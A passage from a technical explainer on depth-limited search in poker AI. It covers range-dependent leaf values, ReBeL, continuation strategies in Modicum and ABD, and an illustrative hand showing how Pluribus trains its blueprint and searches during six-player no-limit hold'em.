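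If player 2 kept to the equilibrium mix, player 1 could always play rock without lowering their expected payoff. The mistake is to hold player 2's strategy fixed while player 1's changes. Meta AI, which developed the later poker program ReBeL, explains that in games with hidden information the value of an action may depend on how often the player chooses it.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a solver that chose equally often among actions of equal value would find the equilibrium by accident. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* therefore uses a variant in which a win counts double whenever either player has chosen scissors. At equilibrium, both players choose rock and paper 40 percent of the time each and scissors 20 percent. The three leaves are again worth zero, so a solver can't work out these frequencies from the leaf values. If it chose all three actions equally often,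 it would lose an average of a third of a point per game to an opponent who always plays rock.

### Values that depend on the ranges

One remedy is to make the value of a leaf depend on how likely player 1 was to choose each gesture. In the ordinary game, let r, p and s be the probabilities that player 1 wrote rock, paper and scissors. If player 2 gives the best possible answer to that mixture, the game is worth

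v(r, p, s) = min(p − s, s − r, r − p)

to player 1. The three terms are player 1's average results against an opponent who always answers with rock, paper or scissors. They add up to zero, so the smallest of them is below zero unless all three are zero, which happens only at one third each. A search that looks one move ahead and uses this function finds the equilibrium.

In poker, the players' ranges take the place of r, p and s. An evaluation function needs the public state and every player's range in that state. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), the paper that introduced ReBeL, calls this combination a *public belief state*.

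A public belief state has a definite value, as a chess position does. To see why, imagine that the two players hand their cards to a dealer without looking at them. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for every hand they might have, and the dealer draws an action using the probabilities for the actual hand. Both players hear every announcement, so both can work out both ranges, and neither knows anything that the other doesn't. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes this construction as two coordinators playing a game without hidden information. The paper argues that a network that takes only the betting and the community cards as input evaluates a position with no well-defined value.

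Range-dependent values at the leaves give the worth of the rest of the hand, but they don't determine which strategy is safe to play there. In Coin Toss, where one player has to guess how a coin landed and the other has seen it, a solver can have the right probabilities and still return an exploitable guessing strategy. A program that uses these values therefore still needs a gadget or a similar precaution at the start of its subgame.

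In practice, the evaluation function is a neural network that returns a separate value for each private hand. With such a network, each CFR iteration goes as follows.

1. Follow the current strategies down to the leaves and compute every player's range at each one.
2. Give the network the ranges and the public state, and get back a value for each hand.
3. Carry those values back up to the earlier decisions and update the regrets there.
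4. Compute the new strategies. They change the ranges at the leaves, so the next iteration has to evaluate the leaves again.

### What information a value function needs

In *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019) proved that in two-player zero-sum games the public state is the smallest context from which one can compute optimal values. If the flop is a king, a seven and a two, the value of a leaf depends on the players' ranges given that flop and the betting so far, not on what they would have done on another flop. A single information set is not enough, because the value of a pair of aces depends on how the opponent will respond to a bet, and that response depends on all the other hands with which the player might have made the same bet.

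The evaluation function must also give accurate values for hands that the current strategy never brings to the leaf. Suppose that during the search player 1 writes paper and scissors half the time each and never writes rock. Player 2's best response is scissors, so player 1 would then win every time by writing rock. CFR can find this improvement only if the function returns the value of rock, even though rock currently has probability zero.

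Kovařík and colleagues distinguish three levels of optimality for a value function. It can be optimal only in situations that arise under the current strategies, also in situations that one player could reach by deviating alone, or in every situation. They prove that the second level is both necessary and sufficient for CFR with a depth limit. In experiments on three quite different games, the algorithm found strategies of low exploitability if and only if its value network was close to optimal.

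Optimal values are not always unique. When player 1 writes each gesture a third of the time, every answer is equally good for player 2. If player 2 always answers with paper, a written rock is worth −1 to player 1, and if player 2 always answers with scissors, it is worth 1. Two networks could return these different values and both be correct. This might make training harder, since the network has no single target to approximate, but Kovařík and colleagues had no trouble with it in practice.

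### Learning range-dependent values

To produce one training example for a value network, a program has to choose a public state and a pair of ranges, then solve the subgame that follows. Training DeepStack took more than a million core hours.

When a network is trained on randomly generated belief states, much of the training can go into situations that competent players would never reach. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to learning to evaluate Go positions by placing stones on the board at random. Random training can succeed on a smaller scale. Kovařík and colleagues trained their networks this way, and the resulting search performed about as well as CFR-D, which solves every subgame to the end.

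ReBeL takes its training examples from self-play instead.

1. Begin with the public belief state at the start of a hand.
2. Build a subgame a limited number of moves deep and run CFR on it, using the current value network at the leaves.
3. Store the belief state together with the value that the search computed for it, as an example for training the network.
4. Choose one of the CFR iterations at random, follow its strategy to a leaf, and repeat the process from there until the hand ends.

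The value in the third step is usually more accurate than the network's estimate for the same belief state, because the search covers several more moves. Near the end of a hand the search reaches actual results, so accurate values appear there first and spread back to earlier positions as training continues.

Bakhtin and colleagues proved that ReBeL converges to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. In a game without hidden information, it reduces to something close to AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. ReBeL also reached superhuman strength in two-player no-limit hold'em with less built-in knowledge of poker than any earlier program. However, training took a lot of computing power. According to NVIDIA, which made the hardware, it used 90 machines with eight graphics processors each.

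Student of Games uses the same kind of values, but it starts with a small subgame and adds to it as the search proceeds, so it can use whatever computing time it has. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), a program for competitive Pokémon battles, began with ReBeL and ended up close to Student of Games. Its network returns one value for each hidden team the opponent might have. Pokémon players move simultaneously and chance events have many possible outcomes, so training needed far more data for each unit of search.

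Work from 2026 makes these networks faster to train and to use. Li and Huang developed TurboReBeL, a training method that accelerates belief learning 250-fold, according to the title of their paper. They used it to train the leaf network for the solver in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026). The solver sends all the leaves to a graphics processor in one batch, which takes about 11.5 milliseconds per iteration on the flop in two-player no-limit hold'em. Meanwhile, the central processor spends slightly longer on other parts of the calculation, so evaluating the leaves adds no time. A whole iteration takes about 54 milliseconds on a desktop machine, for a search tree with more than a billion possible histories.

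### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos proposed another remedy in 2018 that does not require ranges as input. When the search reaches a leaf, the opponent chooses among several *continuation strategies*, each a complete strategy for the rest of the game. Each gives the leaf a different value, so the searching player has to find a strategy that holds up against all of them.

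The opponent must make the same choice at all positions it cannot tell apart. Otherwise its choice could depend on the searcher's hidden cards, as if it could see them.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose player 2 can continue with rock, paper or scissors. Each leaf now has three values, and together they make up the full payoff table of the game. If player 1 chooses any gesture too often, player 2 will continue with the one that beats it, so the search returns a strategy that plays each gesture one third of the time.

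With a shorter list, the search may not find the equilibrium. Suppose player 2 can choose only between the equilibrium mix and always playing paper. Player 1 earns zero against the mix whatever it plays, and s − r against paper. The search will therefore avoid playing rock more often than scissors, but every other strategy is worth zero and looks optimal, including always playing scissors. A real opponent could beat that every time by always playing rock, which was not on the list. The table shows what happens as the list grows.

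| Player 2 may continue with | Strategies that look optimal | An example that passes | What beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the equilibrium mix | all of them | always rock | paper |
| the mix or paper | scissors at least as often as rock | always scissors | rock |
| the mix, paper or rock | paper at least as often as scissors, and scissors at least as often as rock | always paper | scissors |
| the mix, paper, rock or scissors | one third each | one third each | nothing |

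### What the 2018 theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns the ideal case, in which the opponent can choose any continuation at all. It applies to two-player zero-sum games. Let σ₁\* be an equilibrium strategy for player 1, who is doing the searching, and assume that player 1 has followed it up to the start of the subgame. A *pure* strategy is one that never randomizes. To compute player 1's part of an equilibrium within the search, it is enough to know two sets of values:

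- v₂(I | σ₁\*, BR(σ₁\*)) for every information set I of player 2 at the start of the subgame, which is the most player 2 can earn from there against σ₁\*;
- v₁(h | σ₁\*, σ₂) for every leaf h and every pure strategy σ₂ of player 2, which is what player 1 earns from that leaf when player 1 continues with σ₁\* and player 2 with σ₂.

The values at the start of the subgame are there for safety, to keep player 2 from profiting by having played differently earlier in the hand. A search that begins at the start of the game doesn't need them.

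The proof builds on the theorem of Burch and colleagues about safe re-solving.

1. At the start of the subgame, give player 2 the option of stopping and collecting the value from the first set, as in the CFR-D gadget. If one solved this game all the way to the end, player 1's solution would be part of an equilibrium strategy.
2. Now cut the game off at the leaves. Player 2 chooses a probability p(n) for each pure strategy σ₂ⁿ, and player 1 receives Σ p(n) · v₁(h | σ₁\*, σ₂ⁿ) at leaf h. Every strategy is a mixture of pure ones, so player 2 can still do anything that was possible in the full game.
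3. Player 1 continues with σ₁\* after the leaves. Since player 2 can respond in any way, no strategy before the leaves can guarantee player 1 more than σ₁\* does. A solution of the shortened game must therefore guarantee exactly as much, and it forms an equilibrium strategy when player 1 continues with σ₁\* afterward.

No program can meet these conditions in a game the size of hold'em. They require knowing σ₁\*, which is what the search is meant to find, and the number of pure strategies is enormous. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, note that including only the undominated strategies is enough, those that no other strategy always matches or beats. Even so, they count roughly 10²⁵ continuations when the search looks one move ahead in Battleships on a five-by-five board with two small ships.

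A program therefore has to use its blueprint in place of σ₁\* and a short list of continuation strategies in place of every pure strategy. The opponent chooses from the list separately at each information set, so ten continuation strategies and 100 information sets at the leaves give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. But as the rock-paper-scissors table shows, a search can still return a badly exploitable strategy if the list lacks the one continuation that would beat it.

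### How to build the list

Brown, Sandholm and Amos used two methods. The simpler one biases the opponent's blueprint. To make a version that folds more, it multiplies each probability of folding by ten and rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. If the blueprint folds a hand 10 percent of the time, calls 60 percent and raises 30 percent, the biased version folds about 53 percent of the time, calls 32 percent and raises 16 percent. Another version favours calling in the same way, and a third favours raising.

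The biased versions of the blueprint are sensible strategies for an opponent to have. At an equilibrium, every action that a player sometimes takes with a hand has the same expected winnings, so changing how often the player takes each one makes no difference to those winnings as long as the other players don't react. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, each biased version would be a best response to it, as the blueprint is. The versions differ in which of the searching player's mistakes they would exploit.

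The other method generates continuations by looking for weaknesses in the search's answers. It starts with the blueprint as the only continuation and solves a depth-limited subgame from the beginning of the game. It then computes an approximate best response to the solution, adds that response to the list of continuations, and solves again. Computing the response is much easier than solving a game because the searching player's strategy is fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, the procedure could go down the table row by row. The search returns "always rock", so the program adds paper. The next search returns "always scissors", so the program adds rock, and so on until only the equilibrium is left.

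A real blueprint has flaws that a generated continuation may exploit. The searcher would then overestimate the opponent and play too cautiously. Brown, Sandholm and Amos correct for this when a continuation does better against the searcher's blueprint than the opponent's own blueprint does. They lower the continuation's values until the two do equally well.

An experiment in flop hold'em tested how many continuations a program needs. One player again bet three quarters of the pot, a size missing from the blueprint, and the other searched to the end of the first betting round. With the blueprint as the only continuation, the resulting strategy was more exploitable than rounding the bet to a size in the blueprint. With a few more continuations it was much less exploitable, and with 16 it came close to a strategy computed with the three-quarter bet included from the start. Solving to the end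 of the game would have given a slightly better strategy, but the subgame would have been about 10,000 times larger.

### Modicum

The same three researchers built Modicum, a program for full two-player no-limit hold'em, to show how little hardware the method needs. They computed its blueprint in 700 core hours with 16 gigabytes of memory. Modicum plays on a four-core processor and takes an average of 20 seconds for a whole hand.

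On the first betting round, the program searches to the end of the round, where the opponent can choose among ten generated strategies for the rest of the hand. On the second, it also searches to the end of the round, but the opponent has four choices, which are the blueprint and versions of it biased toward folding, calling and raising. To value a leaf on the second round, the program plays out the rest of the hand three times with each of the stored strategies and averages the results. From the third round onward, it solves to the end of the hand.

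Modicum's opponents were Baby Tartanian8, which won the Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2016, and Slumbot, which won it in 2018. Both look up their moves in a precomputed strategy. Computing Baby Tartanian8's strategy took about two million core hours and 18 terabytes of memory, and computing Slumbot's took 250,000 core hours and two terabytes. The table gives Modicum's winnings in mbb/game, with 95 percent confidence intervals, for the full program and two reduced versions.

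| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone, without search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with the blueprint as the only continuation | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several continuations | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

The full program beat both champions by small but statistically significant margins. Against Baby Tartanian8, search improved on the blueprint by 47 mbb/game, and the extra continuations added another 16. Against Slumbot, the extra continuations added 12, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure of that difference. These matches understate the benefit of several continuations, which guard against opponents that adapt to their adversary, because neither champion adapts.

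Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by 63 ± 28, so Modicum was probably the weaker program, though it used less than a thousandth of Libratus's computing resources. Modicum also lacked the theorem's protection against an opponent who deviates early in the hand, because it re-solved unsafely on the first two rounds and the first time it reached the third, on the assumption that the opponent's ranges matched those its own solution predicted.

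Another version replaced the playouts on the second round with a small neural network that predicts each leaf's four values, since playouts may be too slow in longer games. It lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10, about as much as the version with a single continuation. The network had only two layers of 64 units so that it would run fast enough on four cores.

### Which remedy is cheaper

Continuation values are easier for a network to learn than range-dependent values. Modicum's network took 34 numbers describing the position and returned four. For two-player hold'em, a range-dependent network takes more than 2,000 numbers and returns more than 1,000. It also has to learn the result of equilibrium play for any pair of ranges, whereas a continuation-value network only has to learn how fixed strategies do against each other. Brown, Sandholm and Amos estimate that computing an equilibrium in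 a large game takes about 1,000 times as much computation as finding a best response.

During the search, a program can compute continuation values once per leaf and reuse them in every iteration. Range-dependent values change whenever the strategy does, so the program has to recompute them. With the best poker-specific methods, it would have to evaluate each leaf about 500 times. Monte Carlo versions of CFR, which sample hands instead of going through all of them, may change the strategy millions of times, which makes evaluating the leaves after every change infeasible.

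Range-dependent values have advantages too. They don't require a blueprint that is already close to equilibrium, which is why ReBeL can start without one and improve through self-play. Making the network more precise doesn't slow the search, whereas the work of searching with continuations grows in proportion to their number. The network also doesn't need the betting history as input, since two betting sequences that lead to the same pot and ranges have the same best continuation.

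In 2018 the results favoured continuation strategies, because Modicum had beaten earlier champions and DeepStack had not been shown to. ReBeL's success two years later weakened that argument, although ReBeL required far more hardware. Researchers still choose continuation strategies when training is the main constraint. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) describes a program that learns a simplified model of a game while it trains. The program uses continuation strategies because range-dependent values would have required a separate second phase of training. Brown and Sandholm chose continuation strategies for Pluribus because range-dependent values take more computation as the number of players rises, and they let every player choose among four strategies.

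### Opponents who make mistakes after the leaf

Both remedies are designed to protect a player against strong opponents, and they can miss an easy profit against a weak one. Suppose player 2 is known to answer with rock every time. Player 1 should always write paper, but a search that stops after player 1's move and assumes equilibrium play from there still gives all three moves a value of zero.

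In Milec and colleagues' method, Adapting Beyond Depth-limit (ABD), both players choose from a list of continuations at each leaf, so the leaf becomes a table with a row for each of the searcher's strategies and a column for each of the opponent's. To exploit a known opponent, the program replaces the opponent's list with a model of how that opponent plays. Since the model may be wrong, the program assumes it is facing the modelled opponent with probability p and a perfect adversary the rest of the time. Milec and colleagues proved that this gives the best possible strategy under that assumption if the lists are complete.

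One test of ABD used a tiny game of Battleships, with a two-by-two board and one ship that covers a single square. The opponent always shoots at the top left corner last, so the ship should go there. An earlier method, which assumes perfect play beyond the point where the search stops, scored 0.25 when it searched one or two of the opponent's moves ahead, the same as against a perfect opponent. It scored 1.00, a win every time, when it searched three moves ahead. ABD scored 1.00 at every depth. It also found the correct corner on a five-by-five board with more than 10⁵⁰ possible histories, using a list of only three strategies.

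In Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards, ABD earned 4.2 against one flawed opponent and 2.3 against another, while the earlier method earned 1 against each. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, ABD's average was only slightly higher, at 2.54 compared with 2.48.

In these poker tests, the searcher's list contained two strategies, one that only checks and folds and one that bets or calls whenever it can. These were enough to exploit the flawed opponents, but when Milec and colleagues varied p to make the program more cautious, it never reached an unexploitable strategy. They attribute this to the short list.

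## How Pluribus plays a hand against five opponents

Like Modicum, Pluribus computes a blueprint before play, searches a limited distance ahead during a hand, and uses continuation strategies to value the leaves. For the six-player game, Brown and Sandholm changed where each search begins, where it ends, and which players choose a continuation strategy at a leaf.

### Training the blueprint

Pluribus learned its blueprint by playing six-player poker against copies of itself, starting with random play and using no records of human hands. The game is too large to go through in full on every iteration, so Brown and Sandholm used Monte Carlo CFR, which samples a small part of the game each time.

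1. Pick one of the six players as the *traverser*, the player whose regrets this pass will update, and deal the cards at random.
2. Wherever another player has to act, draw one action from that player's current strategy.
3. Wherever the traverser has to act, try every action and follow each one to the end of the hand.
4. Update the regret totals at each of the traverser's decisions, as in ordinary CFR.
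5. Repeat with the next player as the traverser.

Sampling replaces the probabilities by which ordinary CFR multiplies each regret, because positions that the other players seldom bring about are rarely sampled. The third step is possible only in self-play. Facebook AI (2019), which built Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the program can find out how the other players would have responded to a different action because it is playing all of them.

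In the first iterations everyone plays at random, and the regrets from that period can distort the strategy for a long time. In the slides for his thesis talk, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown gives the example of a choice between three actions that pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. Choosing evenly among them earns about −333,333 on average, so after one iteration the two reasonable actions have regrets of 333,333 and 333,334. After that, the better action's lead grows by only one point per iteration. CFR+, a fast variant of CFR, needs 471,407 iterations before it always picks the better action. If iteration t counts t times as much as the first, 970 iterations are enough, because the numbers from 1 to 970 add up to about 471,000.

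Pluribus used a version of this weighting that took less computation. Every ten minutes during the first 400 minutes of training, the program multiplied all its regret totals by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of ten-minute periods so far. The multiplier rose from 1/2 to 40/41. By the end of the 400 minutes, regrets from the first ten minutes had shrunk to 1/41 of their original size, and those from the last ten to 40/41. The program then stopped discounting because the benefit no longer justified the time spent multiplying. In parts of two-player hold'em, the weighting makes CFR converge about three times as fast, and Brown and Sandholm suspect a similar gain for Pluribus.

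The program also saved time by skipping bad actions. After the first 200 minutes, 95 percent of iterations ignored any traverser action whose regret total was below −300,000,000. A regret total can rise only so much per iteration, so an action that far below zero would stay out of use for a while anyway. But a bad action can become a good one as the other players' strategies change, so the remaining 5 percent of iterations tried every action. The program also kept regret totals from falling below −310,000,000 so that skipped actions could return more easily.

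Skipping also made the abstraction more accurate. The blueprint keeps all 169 kinds of starting hand distinct before the flop, but on each later round it sorts every combination of private and community cards into 200 groups. On the flop, a group contains 6,434 combinations on average, many of them with starting hands that a good player would have folded already. When training visits those only one time in twenty, the group's strategy can fit the hands that a good player would still hold. The benefit is larger with six players than with two, because good players in a six-player game fold most of their hands at the first opportunity. The program never skipped actions on the river, where this benefit disappears, or actions that end the hand immediately, which take almost no time to evaluate. Brown and Sandholm suspect that their way of skipping roughly doubled the speed of training.

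The blueprint allows between one and 14 raise sizes at each decision, each a fraction of the pot. Brown and Sandholm chose the sizes by hand, keeping those that earlier versions of Pluribus had used often. The choice is widest before the flop, where Pluribus usually plays without searching. On the turn and river, the first player to bet can bet only half the pot, the full pot or all-in, and later raises can only be the full pot or all-in. The abstraction still contains 664,845,654 betting sequences. Self-play reached 413,507,309 of them, and the program allocated memory for a sequence only when it first came up.

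CFR's average strategy is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium with six players, so Brown and Sandholm had no theoretical reason to prefer it to the current strategy. They kept a running average only for the first betting round. For the later rounds, they saved the current strategy every 200 minutes, starting 800 minutes into the eight-day run, and averaged the saved copies. This approach nearly halved the memory required.

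### Before the flop

The hand that follows is an illustration. The cards, bets and probabilities are invented, but Pluribus would apply these rules to them.

Pluribus is Player 2, the big blind, and holds the nine and eight of spades. Player 3 raises to $300. Players 4 and 5 fold, Player 6 calls and Player 1 folds, so it is Pluribus's turn to act.

Suppose the blueprint includes raises of half the pot and the full pot for Player 3's first action. Calling the big blind would have brought the pot to $250, so these are raises to $225 and $350. The blueprint does not include a raise to $300.

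Before the flop, Pluribus searches only if an opponent's raise is more than $100 away from every size in the blueprint and no more than four players remain in the hand. Three players remain, but $300 is only $50 away from $350, so Pluribus rounds the raise to one of the two nearby sizes. It chooses between them at random, using a formula called the pseudo-harmonic mapping. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) gives the probability of rounding a bet x down to the smaller size A instead of up to the larger size B:

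f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

The sizes x, A and B are fractions of the pot. Player 3's raise adds $200 beyond the call, or 0.8 of a $250 pot, so x = 0.8, A = 0.5 and B = 1. The formula gives (0.2 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 1.8), or one third, so Pluribus treats the raise as $225 a third of the time and as $350 otherwise. The formula comes from exact solutions of simplified poker games.

Suppose the draw comes out at $350. Pluribus looks up the blueprint's strategy for a suited nine and eight after a raise to $350 and a call. The blueprint calls 70 percent of the time, folds 20 percent and raises 10 percent. Pluribus picks an action at random at these frequencies and, in this case, calls. The pot is now $950.

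Rounding can lead to large losses on later rounds, but before the flop the blueprint keeps hands that differ in value separate and includes many raise sizes, so a small difference in bet size should matter less. If Player 3 had raised to $700 and the nearest size in the blueprint were still $350, Pluribus would have searched to the end of the first betting round.

### A range for every player

The flop is the nine of hearts, the six of diamonds and the two of clubs. From here on Pluribus always searches, and the search needs a range for each of the three remaining players.

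Pluribus keeps a list of 1,326 probabilities for every player, including itself, one for each possible pair of private cards. Each probability starts at 1/1,326. When a betting round ends, the program updates each list by Bayes' rule. It takes the probabilities of the player's actions from the blueprint if it has not yet searched during the hand, and otherwise from its latest search. In this hand, the blueprint calls 70 percent of the time with the nine and eight of spades. If it calls 10 percent of the time with the ace and king of spades, because it usually raises with them, then the nine and eight are now seven times as likely as the ace and king in Pluribus's own range. The probability of any hand that the blueprint always folds drops to zero.

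Pluribus has no access to its opponents' strategies, so it computes what it would have done in Player 3's seat with each possible hand and assumes that Player 3 did the same. Player 3's range therefore consists of the hands with which the blueprint would have made the raise.

Each range describes what an outside observer would infer, so Pluribus does not use its own cards to narrow its opponents' ranges. Player 3's range still includes hands with the nine of spades, even though Pluribus holds that card, because the search has to find a strategy for every hand Pluribus might hold. With most of those hands, Player 3 could have the nine of spades.

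After the flop, each player has 1,176 possible hands, and there are about 1.26 billion ways to deal hands to three players. The search starts from all these deals at once, weighted by the probabilities that the ranges imply. Most hands have a probability of zero because the blueprint folds them before the flop.

### Where the search stops

How far ahead Pluribus looks depends on the betting round and on how many players began it.

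| Round being searched | Players at the start of the round | Where the search stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-flop | any number, if no more than four remain | end of the round, before the flop |
| Flop | three or more | before the turn card, or right after the second raise on the flop, whichever comes first |
| Flop | two | end of the hand |
| Turn or river | any number | end of the hand |

Brown and Sandholm count the first bet of a round as a raise, so a raise over that bet counts as the second raise. In this hand, three players see the flop. If all three check, the search stops before the turn card. If Player 3 bets and Player 6 raises, the search stops before anyone responds to the raise. The published pseudocode does not specify how Pluribus chooses an action when play on the flop continues past the point where the search stopped.

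The search is much finer than the blueprint. It treats every hand on the current round separately instead of sorting hands into 200 groups. It considers one to six raise sizes at each decision, typically no more than five, and the subgame contains 100 to 2,000 betting sequences.

### Everyone chooses at the leaf

At each leaf, every player still in the hand picks one of four strategies for the rest of the hand. As in Modicum's search on the flop, these are the blueprint and three versions of it, one biased toward folding, one toward calling and one toward raising. Pluribus multiplies the probability of the favoured action by five and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, whereas Modicum multiplied the probability of folding by ten. The table shows the effect at a decision where the blueprint folds 10 percent of the time, calls 60 percent and raises 30 percent.

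| Continuation strategy | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Biased toward folding | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Biased toward calling | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Biased toward raising | 5% | 27% | 68% |

The players choose simultaneously. As in Modicum, a player's choice cannot depend on cards that player cannot see. If Player 6 holds the king and jack of diamonds at a leaf, they must make the same choice whether Pluribus has a pair of nines or nothing.

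The solver treats this choice as one more action at the end of the subgame. CFR keeps regrets for the four options as it does for folding, calling and raising, and players can mix the options in any proportion. With three players, a leaf has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of choices. Pluribus estimates the value of a combination by playing out the rest of the hand with the chosen strategies.

Suppose that in an early iteration, Pluribus bets on this flop only with very strong hands. Players who call the bet lose less on later rounds with the continuation biased toward folding, so they choose it. Pluribus's strong hands then earn less, while a bluff that continues on the turn earns more. The regrets for betting with weak hands rise, so Pluribus begins to bet some of them.

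In Modicum, only the opponent could choose how to play after the leaf, and the searcher had to follow the blueprint. In practice, this gives the opponent an advantage, and the searcher plays too defensively. An invented two-player example shows why. The table gives a leaf's value to the searcher in dollars.

| Searcher's choice | Opponent follows the blueprint | Opponent raises more |
|---|---|---|
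| Follow the blueprint | 100 | 60 |
| Call more | 80 | 120 |

If the searcher has to follow the blueprint, the opponent will raise more and the leaf is worth only $60, so the searcher may fold a hand that was worth playing. If the searcher can also choose, picking each option half the time earns $90 on average whatever the opponent does. Brown and Sandholm found that letting the searcher choose was simpler and more effective than Modicum's method of lowering the values of the opponent's strategies. It is also theoretically sound for two players.

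To save memory, Pluribus draws one action in advance for each group of hands at each decision and stores only that action, not the probabilities of the continuation strategies. A playout would therefore always take the same action there, but Brown and Sandholm consider this harmless because playouts rarely reach the same decision twice.

The flop strategy needs no rounding, but the values at the leaves still depend on the blueprint's bet sizes. Because Player 3 raised to $300, none of the leaves on this flop exists in the blueprint. Pluribus matches each leaf to the nearest position that does, using a non-random version of the rounding formula.

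### An unexpected bet

In the solution to the first flop search, Pluribus checks with the nine and eight of spades 80 percent of the time. It checks, and so does Player 3. Player 6 then bets $530 into the $950 pot, but the search allowed only bets of $475 and $950.

If Player 6 had bet $475, Pluribus would already have had a strategy for responding, because the solution covers the whole flop up to the leaves. Unlike DeepStack, Pluribus does not search again when an opponent makes a bet that the subgame already includes.

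When Player 6 bets $530, Pluribus adds that size to Player 6's options for every hand Player 6 could hold, then solves the subgame again from the start of the flop. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* explains that Modicum went back only to the point just before the opponent's latest action and took the ranges there from its previous solution.

Those ranges may be wrong after an unexpected bet, because the earlier solution didn't include a $530 bet and its strategies didn't account for one. Player 3, for example, might check more strong hands if Player 6 is likely to bet $530 with weak ones. Pluribus goes back to the start of the flop, which lets its opponents' strategies change at every decision in the round, including those already made. It still relies on its earlier estimates only for the pre-flop betting.

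Going back can produce a solution that conflicts with what Pluribus has already done. It has checked with the nine and eight of spades, but the new solution might always bet with that hand on the flop. This can happen when two actions are equally good, because different searches may choose different ones. If the new solution never checks with the nine and eight of spades, that hand never faces Player 6's bet in the solver's calculations. The quality of its response then doesn't affect the result, so the response could be nonsense. The updated range would also give Pluribus's real hand a probability of zero on the turn.

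Pluribus avoids this by freezing the probabilities at the decisions it has already made in the round, but only for the hand it holds. Its chance of checking with the nine and eight of spades therefore stays at 80 percent. For its other hands, and for all the opponents' hands, the new search can change the probabilities at every decision since the flop. Freezing the opponents' decisions as well would have the same effect as starting the search at the current decision, and would leave Pluribus less prepared for opponents who had changed strategy earlier in the round.

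When a betting round ends, the next search starts from the new card. Everything before that point is fixed, except what it contributed to the ranges.

### Acting on the last iteration

The second flop search produces two strategies. In the last iteration of CFR, Pluribus always calls with the nine and eight of spades. In the average over all iterations, it calls 85 percent of the time, folds 10 percent and raises 5 percent.

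Pluribus calls, following the strategy from the solver's last iteration rather than the average across iterations. The average includes early iterations that still gave weight to bad actions, so playing from it would occasionally lead to a move that later iterations had ruled out. Using the last iteration could make a program more exploitable, but Brown and Sandholm accept this risk because an opponent would have to predict the strategy at the point where the solver happens to stop, which they consider infeasible in practice.

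Pluribus updates the ranges using its average strategy across iterations. The strategy changes from one iteration to the next, and may always call in the last iteration with a hand it folded in many earlier ones. If the program took its ranges from a single iteration, it could rule out hands that good play would sometimes include. In this example, the weight of the nine and eight of spades in Pluribus's own range is multiplied by 0.8 for the check and 0.85 for the call, for a combined factor of 0.68, before the program rescales the range.

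Player 3 folds, and the pot is $2,010.

### The turn and the river

The turn is the king of clubs. Pluribus updates both ranges and starts a new search. This search runs to the end of the hand, so neither player has to choose a continuation strategy. It would have run to the end even if Player 3 had stayed in.

The search keeps all turn hands distinct but sorts river hands into 500 groups. The groups differ for each flop, so they can reflect which hands can still improve on that flop. If the subgame is small enough, Pluribus switches from Monte Carlo CFR to a faster version that updates all hands together and samples only the community cards.

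Pluribus checks, and Player 6 bets $1,005. This is half the pot, one of the bet sizes in the search, so Pluribus takes its response from the solution it already has. It calls, which brings the pot to $4,020.

The river is the three of diamonds. Pluribus searches again, this time without merging any hands because no more cards are to come, and checks. Player 6 bets $2,680, a size the search did not include, so Pluribus adds that bet and solves the whole river again with its check frozen.

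When Player 6 bluffs with a worthless hand, the bluff risks $2,680 to win $4,020, so it breaks even if Pluribus folds 40 percent of the time. To keep such bluffs from making money, Pluribus has to continue with about 60 percent of the hands in its range, and the search determines which ones. It will call with the strongest hands and fold the weakest. A pair of nines on a board with a king falls in between, and the last iteration might call with it 55 percent of the time and fold it the other 45 percent. Pluribus draws a random number and folds this time, but it could call in the same situation on another day.

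Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents' habits, so Player 6's behaviour in this hand does not affect how Pluribus plays the next one. It starts every hand with the same blueprint and equal probabilities for all 1,326 pairs of cards.

### Why Pluribus uses unsafe search

Each of these searches is unsafe because it uses ranges that are correct only if the opponents played as Pluribus calculated. Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* had already shown that this kind of re-solving can produce highly exploitable strategies in some games.

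Brown and Sandholm chose unsafe search anyway because safe methods tend to win less in matches between programs. Unsafe search is also about four times as fast because, unlike a safe method, it can ignore any hand with a probability of zero. Players fold most hands at their first decision in six-player poker, so most hands can be ignored. A safe method would also have lost its two-player guarantee in a six-player hand.

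Suppose Player 6 in the invented hand called before the flop with the five of clubs and the four of hearts, which the blueprint would always have folded to a raise. Those cards make a straight on the river. Pluribus gave them a probability of zero before the flop, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, so Pluribus left them out of all its searches. One such call makes little difference, but a player who often calls with unexpected hands will sometimes be much stronger than Pluribus calculates.

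Pluribus starts each search at the beginning of a betting round to limit the harm that unsafe re-solving can do. In two-player experiments, unsafe re-solving usually gave strategies of low exploitability when it began right after new community cards, since many different cards could have come. But the one serious failure in Brown and Sandholm's 2017 tests, an almost tenfold rise in exploitability, also came from re-solving right after the flop. Unlike the version in that test, Pluribus's version goes back to the start of the round after an unexpected bet. Brown and Sandholm did not measure how much this helps with six players, because poker results vary so much from hand to hand that testing each part of the program separately would have been impractical.

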